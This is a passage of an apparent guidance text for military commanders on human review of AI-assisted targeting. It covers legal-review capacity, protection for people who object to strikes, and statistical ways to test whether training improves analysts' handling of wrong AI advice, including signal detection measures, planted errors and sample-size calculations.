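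The cell with one lawyer and a ten-minute legal review has a limit of 33 planned targets a shift. If headquarters wants 60, the commander can find a second lawyer, which raises the limit to 67, or let 27 targets wait. He could also shorten the review, but then he should sign an order stating the new time and his reasons. Otherwise the lawyer will quietly shorten it herself, and if something goes wrong, the record will show only her approval. The limit has to fall when someone is ill, and the commander should decide in advance which targets wait when nominations exceed it.

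A minimum review time is easy to evade, since an analyst can leave a file open for ten minutes while she works on something else. It works better if she must also record a few specific facts, such as the date of the latest image and who last confirmed what the building is for. An entry that has been on a target list for years should go through the full review again before a strike.

Urgent threats need an exception, which the commander should define before the fighting starts. For a system like Patriot, this would mean criteria based on the weapons the enemy actually has, safe corridors for returning aircraft, and a clear rule about who may switch on the automatic mode and when. He should also have crews rehearse each order with the system in its real settings, so that they learn in an exercise what the order "ready" will make the system do. If a battery has no data link, he can limit what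 it may fire at until the link arrives.

People who object also need protection. Kahn expects armed forces to assign responsibility for accidents with autonomous systems to commanders and operators, much as they do when a ship runs aground. That is reasonable, but it can push people towards whatever is safest for them under the rules. The crew that shot down the Tornado had followed the rules, and investigators found no negligence. A sergeant who stops a nomination can't count on the same outcome. If the "crane" turns out to be a launcher and kills four soldiers, everyone will know who held up the strike, whereas an unnecessary strike on a crane may never be discovered.

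The commander can reduce this imbalance with a written order that anyone may stop a nomination for a stated reason, and that nobody will suffer for a good-faith objection that proves wrong. His staff will probably pay more attention to what happens to the first person who uses the order than to the order itself. He should also name someone outside the cell to whom people can report pressure to approve, because the pressure may come from him. After a bad outcome, he should judge the sergeant by what she could see at the time, as investigators judged the Patriot crew.

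## Testing whether the training worked

A commander who has trained his analysts and improved their working conditions will want to know whether they now make better decisions. Attendance lists, quiz marks and surveys of trust in the software are the easiest evidence to collect, but they don't show what analysts do when the software's advice is wrong.

### Attendance, quizzes and stated trust

Attendance lists and quiz scores don't show whether people will apply their training when they make decisions. For example, the pilots who shut down a healthy engine in the simulator could have repeated what they had been taught.

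Trust surveys are only a little better. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared how much people said they relied on an AI system with how often they followed its advice. The correlation was 0.425, so stated reliance accounted for only 18 per cent of the variation in how often people followed the advice. In the aircraft experiment by Kahn and colleagues, cadets and civilians had almost the same average score for trust in AI (0.61 and 0.59), but the cadets changed their answers only a little over half as often as the civilians.

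Trust can also rise when advice gets worse. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) had 131 people classify geometric shapes or tell real pictures from fake ones, with advice that supposedly came from an AI. When the researchers made the advice worse partway through, participants reported more trust in it and less distrust. A commander who surveyed them at that point might have concluded that the software was improving.

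### What to count instead

An examiner can count five things, but each one alone can mislead.

| Measure | What the examiner counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of right advice | Right recommendations accepted, as a share of all right ones | Someone who accepts everything scores 100 per cent |
| Acceptance of wrong advice | Wrong recommendations accepted, as a share of all wrong ones | Someone who rejects everything scores a perfect zero |
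| Missed events | Targets without an alert that the trainee doesn't report | Someone who reports every vehicle misses nothing, so false reports need counting too |
| Unaided accuracy | Correct answers with the AI off | A skilled analyst may stop looking once the label is there |
| Time | Seconds per decision | Fast decisions may be careless, and slow ones may be impossible on a normal shift |

An overall score can hide what has changed. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people were no better at overriding wrong advice. They did so 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them. The explanations apparently made people a little more willing to follow advice of any kind, which raises the overall score whenever most of the advice is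 right.

### Discrimination and threshold

A course can reduce acceptance of an AI's wrong advice by teaching people to recognise it or by making them reject more advice, whether right or wrong. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, measures these two effects separately. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who have to catch an AI's errors.

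Suppose an analyst finds some recommendations more believable than others. Correct recommendations seem more believable on average, but some wrong ones look convincing and some correct ones look odd. Her discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the average believability of correct and wrong recommendations, in standard deviations. If d′ is zero, she can't tell them apart. Her threshold, c, is how believable a recommendation must be before she accepts it. A negative c means she tends to accept recommendations, and a positive c means she tends to reject them.

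If H is the share of right advice she accepts and F the share of wrong advice she accepts, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve (0 for 50 per cent, about 1 for 84 per cent and about −1 for 16 per cent).

Suppose that before a course trainees accept 95 per cent of the system's correct advice and 40 per cent of its wrong advice, and that afterwards they accept 80 per cent of the correct advice and 15 per cent of the wrong advice. The table also shows what a better course might have achieved. The last column assumes that the system is right 90 per cent of the time and that there are only two possible answers, so anyone who rejects wrong advice gets the right answer.

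| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | c | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 95% | 40% | 1.90 | −0.70 | 91.5% |
| After the course | 80% | 15% | 1.88 | +0.10 | 80.5% |
| After a better course | 95% | 20% | 2.49 | −0.40 | 93.5% |

In every 1,000 decisions, the trainees now accept 25 fewer wrong recommendations but reject 135 more right ones. They would do better by accepting everything without looking, which would make them right 90 per cent of the time. The course made them more suspicious of the advice but hardly improved their discrimination, which is their ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones. The contractor who ran it could still truthfully report that it had cut acceptance of wrong advice by more than half.

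This can happen to real people too. In a study by Peters and Scharlau, participants told to remain sceptical and review each piece of advice performed worse than those given neutral instructions.

Evaluators of other training have had the same problem. Bad News is an online game meant to help people spot misinformation. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* warns that, with certain test items, the game could appear to work merely because players had changed their general tendency to call things true or false. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, found no evidence that the game made people better at telling true Indian headlines from fake ones.

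### When suspicion is worth having

More suspicion may still be what the commander wants. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out how the best threshold follows from discrimination, the base rate and the cost of each error. For advice, let r be the share that is right, and let K be how many times worse it is to accept wrong advice than to reject right advice. The best threshold is then

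c = ln[K(1 − r)/r] / d′.

If both errors are equally bad, the best threshold in the worked case is about −1.16, so the trainees were already slightly too suspicious before the course. If accepting wrong advice is ten times as bad, the best threshold is about +0.06, and the course has moved them almost exactly there. The two groups do equally well when accepting wrong advice is 5.4 times as bad (135 divided by 25). Above that ratio the course has done more good than harm, though the commander might have got the same result more cheaply by ordering his analysts to reject anything doubtful. Only better discrimination would let them make fewer errors of one kind without making more of the other.

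*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction by comparing people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information. It attributes some of the gap in performance to following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and the rest to following it in the wrong cases. If both errors count equally, someone with a d′ of 1.9 could get about 92.6 per cent of decisions right. The trainees' threshold therefore lowered their accuracy by about one percentage point before the course and 12 after it.

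These calculations assume that right and wrong advice vary equally in how believable they seem. An examiner can check this by asking trainees how sure they are of each decision, which shows how they would have done with stricter and looser thresholds.

### Whether the advice changed anyone's mind

*Explain To Decide* (2023) points out that acceptance rates also don't show whether a person judged the advice well or simply agreed with it already. An analyst who would have said "launcher" without the AI still counts as accepting its label "launcher".

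*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes two measures by Schemmer and colleagues that avoid this problem by counting only disagreements between the person and the AI. Relative AI reliance is the rate at which people switched to the right answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the rate at which they kept their answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

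Suppose an analyst judges 200 images, each showing either a crane or a launcher.

| First answers | Images | Final answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 120 | 120 |
| Only the software right | 40 | 10 |
| Only the analyst right | 30 | 27 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 |

She needs practice in accepting the software's corrections, because she accepted only 10 of the 40 it offered her, a relative AI reliance of 25 per cent. This is easy to miss because she ends up agreeing with 130 of its 160 right labels, or 81 per cent. She also agrees with 13 of its 40 wrong labels, but ten of those were her own mistakes as well, and her relative self-reliance is 90 per cent.

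A course can improve one of these measures while worsening the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who got explanations with examples accepted more corrections than people whose explanations only pointed to features. But they also gave up more of their own right answers than people who got no explanation.

Examiners can calculate d′ for disagreements alone, as *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) did with ten datasets containing more than 41,000 judgements. When people disagreed with the AI and it was right, they adopted its answer 34 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, they kept their own right answer 80 per cent of the time. These averages imply a d′ of only about 0.4. The analyst with the 200 images has a d′ of about 1.3 on all advice and 0.6 on disagreements, so a contractor who used one measure before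 a course and the other after it could report a large gain or loss even if the analyst performed no differently.

Numerical advice, such as an estimate of civilian harm, needs a different measure. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves from her first answer towards the AI's. A lawyer who first expects 12 civilian deaths, sees the AI's estimate of four and settles on six has moved three-quarters of the way. Whether that is too far depends on which estimate was better, so an examiner should calculate the weight separately for good and bad AI estimates.

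All these measures require people to answer before they see the AI's advice, and asking for this first answer can make them rely less on the AI, as it did with the veterinary radiologists. Yet 20 of the 22 experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked for one. Peters and Scharlau avoided this problem by having participants judge the same pictures without AI in an earlier session. A unit could do the same, leaving enough time between sessions for people to forget the pictures.

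### Why examiners have to plant errors

Analysts on operations often can't find out whether the software was right. Errors may also be rare. If one label in 50 is wrong, an analyst has to judge about 500 labels to see ten errors, and another analyst will see different ones. Examiners can instead plant known errors in recorded material, which gives every trainee the same errors to find without putting lives at risk. To test whether trainees notice vehicles the software missed, the examiner removes the software's box from some vehicles it did detect.

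Trainees must be able to catch each planted error with the sources they have. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes between whether a warning sign is available in time and whether the person can notice it. Before the test, an experienced analyst with plenty of time should try to find every error. Trainees could catch any error she misses only by luck or general suspicion.

The share of wrong labels also affects how people behave. The next table shows what someone with a d′ of 1.9 would do if she counted both kinds of error equally and used the best threshold for each share of wrong labels.

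| Share of labels that are wrong | Wrong labels she accepts | Right labels she accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17% | 83% |
| 10% | 58% | 98% |
| 2% | 86% | More than 99% |

She is equally good at telling right from wrong in all three rows. But an examiner who planted errors in half of the labels would report that she accepts 17 per cent of wrong advice, although at work she might accept 86 per cent. Real people don't adjust this precisely, and most would be more careful with a target list, but they probably do accept more wrong advice when errors are rarer. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* cites evidence that the mix of items also affected results in tests of that game. Players rated true items as more reliable after the game when the test had equal numbers of true and false items, but not when most were false.

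Testing people at a realistic error rate takes a lot of time. At 72 seconds a label, a test with ten wrong labels takes 24 minutes if half of all labels are wrong, two hours if a tenth are, and ten hours if one in 50 is. A unit could use the two-hour version to compare groups, then add a few errors to recorded material over several months to see what people do when errors are rare. Trainees should know that examiners sometimes plant errors, but not when or how many. Examiners should keep planted errors out of live targeting, because someone might act on one before anybody withdraws it.

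### A randomised test

Suppose a unit wants to know whether a course reduces acceptance of wrong advice from 18 per cent to 8 per cent, roughly the gap between civilians and cadets in the aircraft experiment. It randomly assigns analysts to two groups. One takes the course while the other continues its usual work. Both groups then take the same test in the same week, and whoever scores it doesn't know which group each analyst was in. The second group takes the course after the test.

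The unit wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real, and a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if the course makes no difference. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average, the number of wrong-advice trials needed in each group is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

which gives about 176.

That is enough only if every trial comes from a different person. The unit learns less from ten answers by one analyst than from single answers by ten analysts, because a careless analyst tends to be careless repeatedly. If each person judges m pieces of wrong advice and the correlation between one person's answers is ρ, the unit has to multiply the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten trials per person and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, so each group needs about 335 trials, or 34 people. The correlation is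 a guess until someone measures it in a pilot. If it is 0.3, each group needs 66 people.

The unit also has to check whether the training makes analysts accept less of the right advice. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, each analyst also judges 90 right ones. A group of 34 would be large enough to detect a fall in acceptance of right advice from 95 per cent to 80, as in the worked case. To detect a fall from 95 to 90, the unit would need about 48 people per group, assuming the same correlation. A smaller test might show no significant fall only because it was too small to detect one. The commander should therefore decide beforehand how large a fall to tolerate, and check whether the margin of error rules out a larger one.

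Training could realistically do harm. Raees and Papangelis report that attempts to improve appropriate reliance had positive effects in seven studies, negative effects in five and no clear effect in six. Most of the 22 experiments used people without expertise in the task, so they are a poor guide to how a course will affect analysts.

If the unit has enough people, a third group could try a different procedure instead of the course. Berger and colleagues propose one in which a person and the AI judge each case separately, and a second person makes the decision when they disagree. They simulated this using existing judgements, and in all ten datasets it was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. But when the AI was wrong, it was about 12 points less accurate. It might therefore suit a supply office better than a targeting cell.

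These group sizes are for judging the course, and the same test gives much less information about any one analyst. The hypothetical targeting officer had to reject at least six of eight wrong targets, but an officer who accepts 40 per cent of wrong advice in the long run would still do that by luck nearly a third of the time. A perfect score is also uncertain, and d′ can't be calculated when a rate is 0 or 100 per cent. The usual correction, given in *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022), replaces zero errors with half an error, so someone who accepts none of ten wrong labels gets a rate of 5 per cent. Before a unit clears someone for targeting, it should combine that person's results from several tests.

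### Months later, on new errors and under pressure

A test on the last day of a course shows what people can do while they still remember it. The unit should test again after, say, three months, with new images and a comparison group that hasn't yet taken the course. In *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation through an Online Game Based on the Inoculation Theory*, a five-day game made people better at recognising misinformation, but the gain had disappeared by the follow-up. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* cites evidence that the effects of the Bad News game lasted up to 13 weeks if players got regular reminders.

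A unit that tests after one week and again after three months should test different people each time, because taking the first test is practice for the second. This doubles the number of people it needs.

The unit should also find out whether the training transfers to cases unlike those in the course. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* reports that most evaluations of such games used posts the researchers had written themselves, and that there was little evidence on real ones. An instructor who has spent a day on cranes will tend to fill the test with cranes, so somebody else should choose the cases. The cases should include familiar errors in new images, kinds of error that the course didn't cover, and if possible a new version of the software. The examiner should score each group separately. If trainees catch the cranes but miss a plywood decoy, they have learned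 a list of errors and still need practice in checking.

To add pressure, the examiner can test analysts in the last two hours of a night shift, give them a second task and have headquarters ask why a target is late. Each analyst judges half of the cases under pressure and half in quiet, in random order. If pressure changes only her threshold for approving a target, the commander can set a rule for what she may approve when she is rushed. If her discrimination falls, a rule won't help much, and she needs more time or another person.

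Testing whether pressure weakens the course's effect takes far more people than testing whether the course works. If pressure removed the whole benefit, the unit could need about four times as many decisions to show this as to show the benefit itself. A unit with 68 analysts should therefore run its main test at the pace of a normal shift, because a result from a quiet classroom may not hold at that pace.
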